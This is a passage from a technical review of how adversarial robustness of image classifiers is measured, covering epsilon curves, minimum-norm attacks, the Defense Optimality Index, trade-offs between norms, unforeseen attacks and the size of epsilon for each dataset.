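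A developer could pick whichever ε suited a new method, and readers can't tell whether this happened when a paper reports only one value. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of the 22 papers they counted used a single ε. Of the five papers that covered a wide range, three were about randomised smoothing, a certification method that already produces a distance for every image. Only one of the five, by Maini, Wong and Kolter, measured full curves by attacking a model that did not use randomness.

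*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) found that the ranking of two well-known defences reversed as ε grew: the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry's group and TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with a separate loss term for keeping the model's output stable. At 8/255, under an iterative attack much like PGD, TRADES had 56.8% accuracy and the Mądry network had 48.3%. TRADES also had the larger median minimal distance, 0.037 against 0.030. It was still ahead at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) but behind at 0.15 (about 38/255). Neither the accuracy at 8/255 nor the median distance shows this reversal. The reversal may not matter, since 38/255 is a far larger change than most papers consider.

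A curve can also show whether a model resists perturbations only up to the ε its developers trained it for. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained with the maximum-margin and adversarial method on four datasets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the slope changed at about 0.1, the training ε. They suggest this could be a sign of overfitting to that value. Training may have moved the boundaries just far enough to put many images slightly beyond 0.1, which improves the score at 0.1 but does little against an attacker with a limit of 0.12. The curves for CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs had no such bend, so this is worth checking for but isn't a general rule.

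### Tracing a curve with minimum-norm attacks

An attack such as PGD searches for any perturbation within a fixed ε that causes an error. Dong and colleagues describe how to get a curve of accuracy against ε from such an attack by using binary search to find the smallest ε at which it succeeds on each image. Narrowing a range of 32 steps in ε to a quarter of a step takes seven runs of the attack per image, because 2⁷ × 0.25 = 32.

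A minimum-norm attack searches directly for the minimal distance d(x), the size of the smallest valid perturbation that causes an error.

Scionis and colleagues adapted Auto-PGD, one of AutoAttack's components, to do this. Instead of keeping ε fixed, their version changes the size of the ball during the search:

1. Use the gradient to estimate the distance to the nearest decision boundary, and start with a ball of that radius.
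2. Take a gradient step and project the result back into the ball.
3. If the model misclassifies the new image, shrink the ball towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. If not, expand it.
4. Repeat, changing the radius by less and less, and return the smallest successful perturbation.

The curve measured with any attack is on or above the true one. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image brings the measured curve closer to the true curve.

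A full curve need not take much more computation than a single point. In Scionis and colleagues' tests, AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes through the model per image to get one 2-norm figure, and their largest set of attacks used 12,000 to get the whole curve. The smallest set used 4,000, which is sometimes enough to reject a candidate early. For example, one candidate's curve after 4,000 passes was lower at every ε than an established defence's curve after 12,000. More passes could not have raised the candidate's curve, so it would also have ranked lower under the full test. The established defence's curve is only an upper bound, though, and a stronger attack might still lower it.

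### Turning the curve into one score

A leaderboard needs a single number for each model, and a curve doesn't supply one. Scionis and colleagues use the area under it. If ρ(ε) is a model's robust accuracy as a fraction, then

area = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to the value at which every model's accuracy is zero

This area equals the average minimal distance, because an image with distance d counts as a success from ε = 0 up to d and so adds d/N to the area, where N is the number of images. In the ten-image example, the area is 9.3 steps for model A and 8.0 for model B.

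Scionis and colleagues then divide by the area for an imaginary best defence, which they call the defence frontier. For each image, the frontier takes the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves:

d*(x) = the largest d(x) among all models in the pool

Defense Optimality Index (DOI) = the model's area ÷ the frontier's area

With only A and B in the pool, the frontier's ten distances are 5, 1, 9, 6, 10, 9, 11, 13, 15 and 30, and their average is 10.9. A's index is 9.3 ÷ 10.9, or 85%, and B's is 73%. A ranks first on the index even though B is 20 points ahead at 8/255.

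### Thirty models compared at many epsilons

Scionis and colleagues tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and ten ImageNet models, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. They ranked the models under AutoAttack at ten values of ε. In the 2-norm on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved by at least five places in the ranking somewhere in the range of ε. In the infinity-norm on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places.

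Changes in rank can make small differences look large. At the standard epsilon of 4/255, the top three ImageNet models had accuracies of 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%. The first and third differ by only nine images out of 1,000, so a move of two places among these models could easily be chance.

Some reversals in the 2-norm results are too large for that explanation to cover. At the standard 2-norm ε of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 network by Maini and colleagues had 58.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 71.1% for a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues. The Maini network was ahead at larger ε, and its index is also slightly higher, at 60.4% against 59.5%. The Wang network was trained for the infinity-norm and is not the 2-norm model that leads RobustBench.

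The table lists five pairs, including this one, in which the model with the lower accuracy at the standard ε has the higher index. Accuracies are from AutoAttack and indices from the 12,000-pass tests, both in per cent.

| Dataset, norm and standard ε | Models compared | Robust accuracy at the standard ε | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2-norm, 0.5 | Maini and Wang | 58.9 and 71.1 | 60.4 and 59.5 |
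| CIFAR-10, 2-norm, 0.5 | Jiang and Wang | 62.2 and 71.1 | 73.9 and 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10, infinity-norm, 8/255 | Gowal and Wang | 66.5 and 67.8 | 87.7 and 83.7 |
| CIFAR-10, infinity-norm, 8/255 | Pang (2022 model) and Xu | 62.5 and 64.8 | 81.7 and 79.5 |
| ImageNet, infinity-norm, 4/255 | Singh and Rodríguez-Muñoz | 51.3 and 53.9 | 79.5 and 75.0 |

A model that led at every ε would also have the larger area under its curve, so the curves in each of these pairs must cross. In the most striking case, the Jiang network is almost 9 points behind the Wang network at ε = 0.5, yet its average minimal distance is 24% larger. It ranks 14th of 20 at the standard ε but third by the index.

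Some of the changes in ranking in the 2-norm come from the choice of models. Only four of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks were trained specifically for the 2-norm. Wang's was trained for the infinity-norm, Jiang's for the 1-norm and Maini's for three norms at once. There is little reason to expect such different training to produce curves of the same shape.

The infinity-norm rankings were much steadier. Scionis and colleagues report only one infinity-norm pair that reversed at an ε larger than the standard one. On ImageNet, a model by Chen and Lee had 45.2% robust accuracy at 4/255 and one by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had 53.9%, but Chen and Lee's model did better at larger ε. The three infinity-norm pairs in the table must also reverse at some ε, either above or below the standard one. If any of them reverse above it, the count of one is too low.

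No CIFAR-10 model moves more than two places between the infinity-norm ranking at 8/255 and the ranking by index. Twelve of the 20 models were trained for the infinity-norm, which probably helps keep the two rankings similar. For models trained and tested in that norm, the order at 8/255 seems to be a good guide to the order over the whole curve, except when scores are close. Risse and colleagues' much smaller networks show that it can be a poor guide when the training methods are very different.

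### Weaknesses of the index

DOI scores depend on the other models in the pool. Suppose a third model joins A and B and has a distance of 60 steps on image 10, but doesn't beat the better of A and B on any other image. The frontier's average rises from 10.9 to 13.9, so A's index falls from 85% to 67% and B's from 73% to 58%, though neither model has changed. Scores from different pools are therefore not comparable. Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed pool for later papers to use for this reason.

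The order of A and B stays the same, because the index divides both areas by the same number. The index therefore ranks models by average minimal distance, a measure that papers used long before DOI. Dividing by the frontier makes the scores easier to read.

A more serious problem is that the area gives every ε equal weight. A one-point lead between 20/255 and 21/255 adds as much as a one-point lead between 4/255 and 5/255, even if nobody cares about perturbations that large. In the ten-image example, A's higher index depends on image 10, which has a distance of 30. If that distance were 16, A's robust accuracy would not change at any ε below 16/255, but its average distance would fall to 7.9, just below B's 8.0.

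Research on certified robustness suggests that this problem also arises in practice. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image, returns the most common label and certifies a radius within which that label can't change. Papers often compare smoothed models by their average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average, and that the average is extremely sensitive to improvements on easy images. They also found that existing training methods raised the average while making models less robust on hard images. To demonstrate the metric's weakness, they reached a record average on CIFAR-10 with tricks such as discarding hard training images.

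The area under an attack-based curve has the same weakness in principle. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10's test images at any ε, so its curve never reaches zero and its area is infinite. Even with infinity-norm distances capped at 1, the full pixel range, it would have an average distance of 25.5/255, more than three times the standard ε. A developer could raise a serious model's index in the same way, though to a lesser degree, by greatly increasing the distances for images that were already safe.

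Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area doesn't show whether a defence is stronger against small or large perturbations, and they advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose. They also point out that the index barely changes between 4,000 and 12,000 passes, and that the order is identical in six of eight combinations of norm and dataset. This is good evidence that the measurement is stable, but it doesn't show that equal weighting is the right choice.

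### When a single epsilon is enough

If something in the real world limits the attacker, that limit determines ε. For example, if an attacker can overwrite only the two lowest bits of each 8-bit colour value, no value can change by more than 3 steps. The relevant figure is then robust accuracy at 3/255, which also covers every smaller perturbation. Performance at 8/255 is irrelevant to this threat, and an index that included it could rank the wrong model first. The 3/255 figure is slightly pessimistic, since the attacker can't make every change of up to 3 steps, but it measures robustness to this attacker far better than an average over all perturbation sizes.

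When a user has only a rough idea of the limit, the sensible score is an average of the robust accuracies at the possible limits, weighted by how likely each limit is. If the limit has a 75% chance of being 4/255 and a 25% chance of being 12/255, model A from the ten-image example scores 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 20 = 57.5%, and model B scores 62.5%. B is the better choice here, although A has the higher index.

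This defence of a single ε rarely applies to benchmark papers, which mostly use 8/255 because earlier papers did. For them, comparing curves is safer. If one model's curve is above the other's throughout, the choice of ε doesn't affect the ranking, and if the curves cross, readers can see where.

### When every model scores near zero

A standard ε can also be too large to separate the models. Undefended networks usually have a robust accuracy close to zero at 8/255, even if they differ at smaller ε. Because of this floor effect, their scores can't be used to tell which model is weaker.

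Torp and colleagues had this problem when they compared face-recognition networks at an ε of 0.031. Several of the networks were trained to stop an attacker from reconstructing the training photographs, a privacy goal unrelated to adversarial examples. They judged the comparison uninformative at this ε and repeated it at smaller values. The table gives AutoAttack results, in per cent, for four networks with the same architecture and training photographs.

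| Network | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.031 | ε = 0.0025 | ε = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy defence | 95.8 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 89.9 |
| BiDO | 92.8 | 0.0 | 12.1 | 84.7 |
| MID | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 77.0 |
| TL-DMI | 91.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The BiDO and TL-DMI networks differ by almost 85 points at an epsilon of 0.0005 and are tied at 0.031. An ordinary image file can't store changes as small as 0.0005, but Torp and colleagues wanted to know which networks are the most sensitive to tiny changes, and the results show that.

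Using a weaker attack can also avoid a floor, but the results are harder to interpret. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) compared 326 ImageNet models and found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all those without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. For its main results, the paper instead combined the one-step fast gradient sign method with ten-step PGD, both at 8/255, and expressed accuracy under attack as a fraction of clean accuracy. The average score was 0.20, compared with 0.04 under AutoAttack.

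The weaker attacks separated the models, but the differences partly reflected how hard it was for those attacks to find an error. Models trained with a long modern recipe called A1, which doesn't include adversarial training, averaged 0.47 under the weaker attacks, close to the 0.52 for a group of adversarially trained models. Under AutoAttack, the A1 models averaged 0.05 and the adversarially trained ones 0.68. The A1 models were therefore much less robust than their first score suggested. Keeping the strong attack and lowering ε, as Torp and colleagues did, avoids this mistake.

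Floors can affect well-designed studies of several ε values too. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) tested whether a score measured at one 2-norm ε could predict how many further images a model would lose at a larger one. The study used a pool of 40 encoders, which are networks that turn images into lists of features, and defined the loss as a flip rate:

flip rate = the share of images that fail at the larger ε, among those that pass at the smaller ε

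In the ten-image example, model A's robust accuracy falls from 70% at 4/255 to 50% at 8/255, so two of seven images (29%) flip. For model B, one of eight (12.5%) flips. Between ε = 0.10 and 0.15, the score and the flip rate had a rank correlation of 0.73 across the encoders, and the correlation was at least 0.5 for nine of the ten pairs of ε values. The paper describes the comparison between 0.30 and 0.40 as saturated because most encoders failed at 0.40. When nearly every remaining image flips for nearly every model, flip rates vary too little for the score to predict much.

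A curve of robust accuracy against epsilon makes it easy to see where models have fallen to 0%. Three of Scionis and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks have an infinity-norm robust accuracy of exactly 0.0% at 8/255, but their indices are 13.5%, 10.3% and 1.3%, so the average distance to an error is about ten times as large for the strongest as for the weakest.

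## How the ranking changes with the norm and the type of perturbation

A full robustness curve still describes only one norm. Two models can tie in the 2-norm while one is clearly better in the infinity-norm and the other in the 1-norm.

### Two linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes w·x + b, the weighted sum of the input values plus a constant b. The sign of the result determines the class, so an attacker has to push the result to zero.

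An attacker with an infinity-norm limit can move every value by ε, which changes the result by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With a 1-norm limit, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on the value with the largest weight, which changes the result by ε times that weight. With a 2-norm limit, the greatest change is ε times the 2-norm of the weights. In each case, if we ignore the limits on valid pixel values,

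minimal distance = |w·x + b| ÷ (dual norm of w)

The infinity-norm and the 1-norm are duals of each other, and the 2-norm is its own dual. Suppose two classifiers, each with four inputs, both give a result of 1 on the same image. The first has weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second has weights (½, ½, ½, ½).

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w, first and second | Minimal distance, first | Minimal distance, second |
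|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-norm | 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2-norm | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1-norm | 1 and ½ | 1 | 2 |

The first classifier is twice as robust in the infinity-norm, the second is twice as robust in the 1-norm, and they are equally robust in the 2-norm. The differences in the infinity-norm and 1-norm grow with the number of inputs. If the second classifier spread its weight evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and kept a 2-norm of 1, its minimal distance would be 0.018 in the infinity-norm and 55 in the 1-norm, while the first classifier's would still be 1 in both.

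### Measured differences between norms

Trained networks show the same pattern. Here are some of Scionis and colleagues' AutoAttack results on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, in per cent. Both of Rade's networks are ResNet-18s.

| Network | Norm used in training | Infinity-norm, 8/255 | 2-norm, 0.5 | 1-norm, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade (C10) | Infinity | 57.6 | 65.7 | 5.3 |
| Rade (C11) | 2 | 44.1 | 77.1 | 43.1 |
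| Wang (C19) | Infinity | 67.8 | 71.1 | 11.3 |
| Jiang (C8) | 1 | 35.5 | 62.2 | 52.0 |
| Maini (C9) | 1, 2 and infinity | 35.5 | 58.9 | 41.3 |

C10 leads C11 by 13.5 points in the infinity-norm but trails it by 11.4 in the 2-norm and 37.8 in the 1-norm. A different one of the five networks ranks first in each norm. The linear example suggests why C10 and C19 have low 1-norm figures. Training against the infinity-norm penalises a large total sensitivity to all the pixel values but does much less to limit sensitivity to any single value. A 1-norm attacker can concentrate on the most sensitive values.

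These reversals don't depend on the choice of ε. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 models by the area under the whole curve, a network by Gowal came first in the infinity-norm but 16th in the 2-norm, 14th in the 1-norm and 13th in the 0-norm. A network trained for the 0-norm came first in that norm and 18th in each of the other three.

The ranking changed less on ImageNet, where three models by Singh ranked in the top four in every norm. All ten ImageNet models were trained with the infinity-norm, so differences in training norm could not reorder them. Even so, one model by Chen and one by Debenedetti scored 45.2% and 46.0% in the infinity-norm, but 8.6% and 36.0% in the 1-norm at ε = 40.

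### Accuracy under the union of several norms

Union accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation in every norm considered. It measures robustness to an attacker who can choose the norm separately for each image. An image that passes this test also passes each single-norm test, so union accuracy can't exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy. Wang's network therefore has a union accuracy of at most 11.3%, although its accuracy in the infinity-norm is 67.8%. The limit for Maini's network is 35.5%.

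Single-norm accuracies don't determine the union accuracy. If a model withstands attacks in one norm on 70% of images and in another on 60%, its union accuracy could be anywhere from 30%, if the failures overlap as little as possible, to 60%, if every image that fails in the first norm also fails in the second. In practice the failures overlap a lot. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reports single-norm and union accuracies for more than 30 models, and the union accuracy is never more than 4 points below the lowest single-norm accuracy.

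If that also holds for Rade's C11, its union accuracy is about 39% or more, which would be higher than that of Maini's network, even though Maini's was trained for all three norms and C11 for only one. This is a guess, because Jiang and Singh's models had all been trained for several norms. Running the attacks on the same images would show whether it's right.

Gaps between infinity-norm and union accuracy are common on the public leaderboard. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models and found that accuracy in the worst norm was on average 23.5 points below the infinity-norm figure. Averaging over the norms gave a drop of 12.3 points, which understates the worst-norm drop by about half.

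Some papers use the word "union" for an average. *Generalist++* (2025) defines union accuracy as the mean of the AutoAttack results in the infinity-norm and the 2-norm. By that definition, C10 would have a union accuracy of 61.7%, but its true union accuracy over those two norms is at most 57.6%.

Two union accuracies are also comparable only if they use the same ε for each norm. For ImageNet, Jiang and Singh use a 1-norm ε of 255 and a 2-norm ε of 2, whereas Scionis and colleagues use 40 and 3. *S2O* (2026) claims the best union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two settings, but one uses an infinity-norm ε of 2/255 instead of the usual 8/255, and the other uses a 2-norm ε of 1.5 instead of the usual 0.5, so neither result is comparable with those at the usual values.

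### Why robustness in one norm can cost robustness in another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for one artificial task no classifier can do well against both infinity-norm and 1-norm perturbations. Every input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features. Each weak feature is a random number whose average is η times the label, where η is tiny. A classifier can rely on the strong feature, like the first linear classifier above, or add up the weak ones, like the second.

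Let the infinity-norm attacker change every feature by up to 2η, and let the 1-norm attacker make changes that add up to 2.

1. Take an input labelled +1. The infinity-norm attacker subtracts 2η from every weak feature, so their averages become −η. The strong feature is still usually +1.
2. Take an input labelled −1. The weak features already average −η. The 1-norm attacker reverses the strong feature, which is now usually +1.
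3. The altered inputs from steps 1 and 2 follow exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. Any accuracy it gains on one group it loses on the other.
4. The same argument works with the labels swapped. The error rate averaged over the two attackers is therefore at least 50%, no better than answering +1 every time.

Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that the theorem applies to real images, which are much more complicated, so they looked for the trade-off in experiments. On CIFAR-10, with an infinity-norm ε of 4/255 and a 1-norm ε of 2000/255 (about 7.8), a network trained for the infinity-norm had 71.0% robust accuracy in that norm but only 16.4% on the union. A network trained for the 1-norm had 53.1% on the union. The best result on the union, 61.1%, came from training on whichever of the two perturbations was worse for each image.

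Without a trade-off between norms, one network could match the best specialist in each norm (71.0% and 66.2%) and reach a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. The best joint network fell 5 points short of that. This modest gap is evidence of what 2019 training methods could achieve, and it doesn't establish how well a joint network could do with better methods.

An attacker can also mix norms in one image, for instance by using half of each budget. This lowered the joint network's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing gives no advantage against a linear classifier, and Tramèr and Boneh take the small drop as a sign that the network is close to linear near the test images.

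In their MNIST experiments, networks trained for the infinity-norm learned to ignore pixel values below ε. Most MNIST pixels are zero, so an infinity-norm attacker couldn't raise them enough to matter. A 1-norm or 2-norm attacker can raise a few pixels well past the threshold, but the gradient below it is zero, so PGD doesn't find those changes. A network trained on all three norms also learned to ignore small pixel values and looked robust to gradient-based attacks, but its accuracy was only about 50% once gradient-free attacks were added. High measured accuracy in a norm that a model wasn't trained for therefore needs to be checked with gradient-free attacks.

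### Training for several norms

Most later methods differ in which perturbations they train on. The table gives Jiang and Singh's comparison for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the usual ε values. Each figure is a percentage averaged over five runs.

| Method | Perturbations used in training | Clean | Infinity-norm | 2-norm | 1-norm | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | All three, averaged | 84.6 | 40.8 | 68.4 | 52.1 | 40.1 ± 0.8 |
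| E-AT | 1-norm or infinity-norm, at random | 82.2 | 42.7 | 67.5 | 53.6 | 42.4 ± 0.6 |
| MAX | The worst of the three | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 ± 0.7 |
| RAMP | The worse of 1-norm and infinity-norm, plus an extra loss | 81.2 | 46.0 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 44.6 ± 0.6 |

AVG has the highest 2-norm and clean accuracy but the lowest union accuracy. RAMP, Jiang and Singh's own method, has the highest union accuracy but the lowest 2-norm accuracy. Its extra loss term penalizes differences between the network's outputs for the 1-norm and infinity-norm versions of an image. RAMP's 0.6-point lead over MAX in union accuracy is about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. The figures for the other methods also come from an earlier paper.

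RAMP's advantage over E-AT is better supported. RAMP's union accuracy was 53.3% against E-AT's 51.6% on a large CIFAR-10 network, and 29.1% against 23.4% on an ImageNet transformer. In the ImageNet test, however, E-AT was 2.4 points ahead in the infinity-norm, so a leaderboard for that norm alone would have ranked E-AT above RAMP.

The gap between methods also depends on the ε values. MAX leads E-AT by 1.6 points in the table. With a 2-norm ε of 1.5 instead of 0.5, the lead grows to 10.1 points (35.6% against 25.5%), because the 2-norm becomes the hardest of the three and E-AT never trains on it.

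E-AT's main attraction is that it takes little extra training. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lₚ-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), which introduced it, found that three further passes through the CIFAR-10 training data, or one through ImageNet, can make a network trained for one norm robust in all three. Low 1-norm accuracy can therefore often be improved quickly, and a model's single-norm training is a poor guide to how robust it could become with fine-tuning.

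A more recent approach, *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), gives some layers of a network four alternative versions, one chosen for clean accuracy and one for each norm, and a small router picks a version for each input. Zhang and Wang report union accuracy 2.4 points above the best competing method on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points above it on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. An attacker can try to steer an image to the wrong version, so they exclude versions that are very weak in any norm. Abrupt switching between versions can also hinder gradient-based attacks, so I would want to see an attack aimed at the router before relying on a 2-point gain.

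### Changes that no small norm captures

Many changes that leave a picture easy to recognise exceed the usual limits in the infinity-norm, 2-norm and 1-norm. The table compares three such changes with the usual CIFAR-10 limits.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | Infinity-norm | 2-norm | 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ε, for comparison | 0.031 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Brighten every value by 20/255 | 0.078 | 4.3 | 241 |
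| Turn a mid-grey 5×5 square black | 0.5 | 4.3 | 37.5 |
| Shift an image that is half black and half white sideways by one pixel | 1 | 9.8 | 96 |

The black square changes 25 of the 1,024 pixels and the shift changes 32, so both are small, but only in the 0-norm, which counts changed pixels. A model that withstands every change to 25 pixels also withstands every 5×5 patch, but few papers report 0-norm results. In a more detailed picture, a one-pixel shift can change nearly every pixel, which makes it large in the 0-norm too.

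Robustness to rotations and shifts can be almost unrelated to infinity-norm robustness. Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Their network trained against infinity-norm attacks classified about 9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under the worst such change, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary network. A network trained on rotations and shifts reached about 83%, but 0.0% against infinity-norm attacks. A network trained on both reached 65.7% when the attacker could choose either type, and 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with weaker noise. Combining the two types helped the attacker much more than combining two norms did.

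Some researchers replace pixel norms with a perceptual distance. The most common, LPIPS, compares the features that a neural network computes for the original and perturbed images, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms do. LPIPS distances depend on the network, so papers that use them must also use the same network for their results to be comparable.

### Evidence that robustness transfers to unforeseen attacks

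An unforeseen attack is one that the developers didn't use in training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark from six such attacks: 1-norm perturbations, elastic warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, and adversarially placed fog, snow and striped noise. They measured a model's accuracy under each attack at six strengths, divided it by the accuracy of the best model trained against that attack, and averaged the results into a score out of roughly 100.

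On ImageNet-100, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 14.0. Infinity-norm training raised the score to as much as 42.3, and 2-norm training to 50.7. 2-norm training helped substantially against every attack except fog, even elastic warping and snow, which look nothing like 2-norm noise.

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, found something similar for 16 CIFAR-10 models under nine types of attack, including colour changes, spatial distortions and LPIPS-bounded changes, at 20 strengths each. Their average score also compares each model with models trained specifically against each attack. A model trained for three norms came first with 67.76, and one trained only for the 2-norm, with a million synthetic images, came second with 65.44. A model trained for the infinity-norm did best against elastic warping, but its score was only 38.48.

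Training for several norms seems to help further. Jiang and Singh tested CIFAR-10 networks on six attacks the networks had not been trained on: 0-norm perturbations, fog, snow, striped noise, elastic warping and JPEG changes. Networks trained for one norm withstood all six on 12.8% to 19.1% of images, compared with 21.9% to 26.1% for networks trained for several norms.

### Evidence that the ranking does not transfer

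Models trained with norm-bounded attacks usually do better on these benchmarks than models without adversarial training, but a higher norm-bounded score often doesn't mean a higher score on unforeseen attacks. When Kang and colleagues raised the infinity-norm training ε from 8/255 to 16/255, the infinity-norm score rose from 82.6 to 89.1, while the unforeseen-attack score fell from 42.2 to 37.5. A developer choosing between the two models by infinity-norm score alone would therefore have picked the one that did worse on unforeseen attacks.

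A later version of the same paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, uses eight attacks on the full ImageNet dataset and reports plain average accuracy. The infinity-norm column below shows accuracy under PGD at 4/255, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Adversarial training | Infinity-norm | Unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Infinity-norm, 8/255 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
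| ResNet-50 | 2-norm, 5 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | None | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| ConvNeXt-base | Infinity-norm, 4/255 | 58.0 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base | Infinity-norm, 4/255 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | None | 15.3 | 27.7 |

Among the three ResNet-50s, both kinds of adversarial training improve robustness to unforeseen attacks, and the 2-norm network scores highest despite its lower infinity-norm accuracy. The link between infinity-norm accuracy and robustness to unforeseen attacks is even weaker across architectures. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no measured infinity-norm robustness, yet it scores almost twice as high on unforeseen attacks as the infinity-norm ResNet-50. This shows that infinity-norm accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between models that differ in size and training data. It doesn't show that adversarial training is useless, because ConvNeXt-V2-large is also larger, newer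 and trained on more data.

Averages over attacks also hide large differences. Under the JPEG attack, the adversarially trained ViT-base classifies 52.6% of images correctly and DINOv2 classifies 14.3%. Under an attack that overlays coloured polygons, the ViT-base drops to 8.1%, while DINOv2 reaches 46.2%. Which model is safer depends on which of these attacks an attacker is likely to use.

Worst-case scores are far lower. Dai and colleagues also scored each model by its weakest result among the 180 combinations of attack and strength, and the best of the 16 models scored 3.30 out of roughly 100. None of the top three models by average score was in the top three by worst case. The worst-case score is a harsh measure because a single very strong setting can decide it, but an attacker who is free to choose would look for that setting.

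None of these benchmarks includes printed patches, such as stickers on a road sign, in its main score, so the scores offer little guidance on that threat. If a system faces it, testing the system with patches of a realistic size would be more informative than any of the rankings above.

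## Whether a chosen epsilon is the right size

The definition of robust accuracy assumes that every image in the ε-ball has the same correct label as the original. If ε is too large for the data, some images in the ball show something else, and a model that classifies them correctly is marked wrong. How large ε can be depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the usual 8/255 already seems too large for some images.

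### Distances between classes

Suppose two images with different correct labels are a distance D apart. Averaging them pixel by pixel gives an image that is D/2 from each, so once ε reaches D/2, the average lies in both ε-balls. A model can give it only one label, and that label is wrong for at least one of the two originals. No classifier can therefore have a robust accuracy of 100% when ε is D/2 or larger.

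Risse and colleagues measured the distance between images of different classes in several datasets, mostly on subsets of 10,000 images and after removing duplicates. The table gives the smallest distance they found and half that distance. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64×64 images.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, infinity-norm | Half of that | Half, in steps of 1/255 | Half the smallest distance, 2-norm |
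|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 | 112 | 1.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 | 46 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 34 | 1.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.27 | 0.135 | 34 | 2.6 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 | 9 | 0.45 |

An ε of 8/255, or about 0.031, is 90% of the limit for traffic signs, 23% for CIFAR-10 and 7% for MNIST. The ε of 0.3 used in many MNIST papers is within the MNIST limit but more than eight times the limit for traffic signs. The usual CIFAR-10 value for the 2-norm, 0.5, is also slightly too large for traffic signs. The same ε can therefore be harder to defend against on one dataset than on another, so a robust accuracy of 60% at 8/255 would be a different achievement on each.

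Risse and colleagues say that a classifier has to trade accuracy against robustness once ε reaches the full distance between two images with different labels, because an attacker can then turn one image into the other. By the averaging argument, the conflict starts at half that distance, because an attacker can then turn either image into the average of the two.

These limits are rough because the smallest distance comes from a single pair of images. Exceeding the limit slightly may affect only one image in 10,000. For traffic signs, the distance to the nearest image of another class ranges from 0.07 to 0.62. A larger sample might also contain a closer pair. The distances don't predict difficulty very well either, since CIFAR-10, with 10 classes, has the same smallest distance as Tiny ImageNet, with 200.

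A bigger problem is that the calculation only compares images in the dataset. People can recognise a digit or an animal in pictures that no dataset contains, so the correct label may change well before ε reaches half the distance.

### Models that keep an answer they should change

An image can also change its meaning while the model's answer stays the same, which is the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that networks ignore many changes that matter, as well as overreacting to irrelevant ones. Robust accuracy can't reveal this failure because it uses the original label for the whole epsilon ball, so the unchanged answer counts as correct.

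*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes an MNIST classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white, with the cut-off at 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so changes of less than 0.5 rarely affect the rounded image, and the classifier is very robust in the infinity-norm. But if someone draws extra strokes on a 1 in a grey of 0.49, a person may see a 4, while the rounding erases the strokes and the classifier still outputs 1.

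Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how often this can happen within the ε-balls that MNIST papers use. Their infinity-norm procedure doesn't need a model:

1. Take a test digit, such as a 3.
2. Slightly rotate, shift, stretch or resize training digits of other classes, which should leave their labels unchanged.
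3. Find the transformed digit that is closest to the 3.
4. Move the 3 towards that digit as far as ε allows.

They made 100 images this way at each ε and edited another 50 by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. The table shows the share of altered images that people gave a new label.

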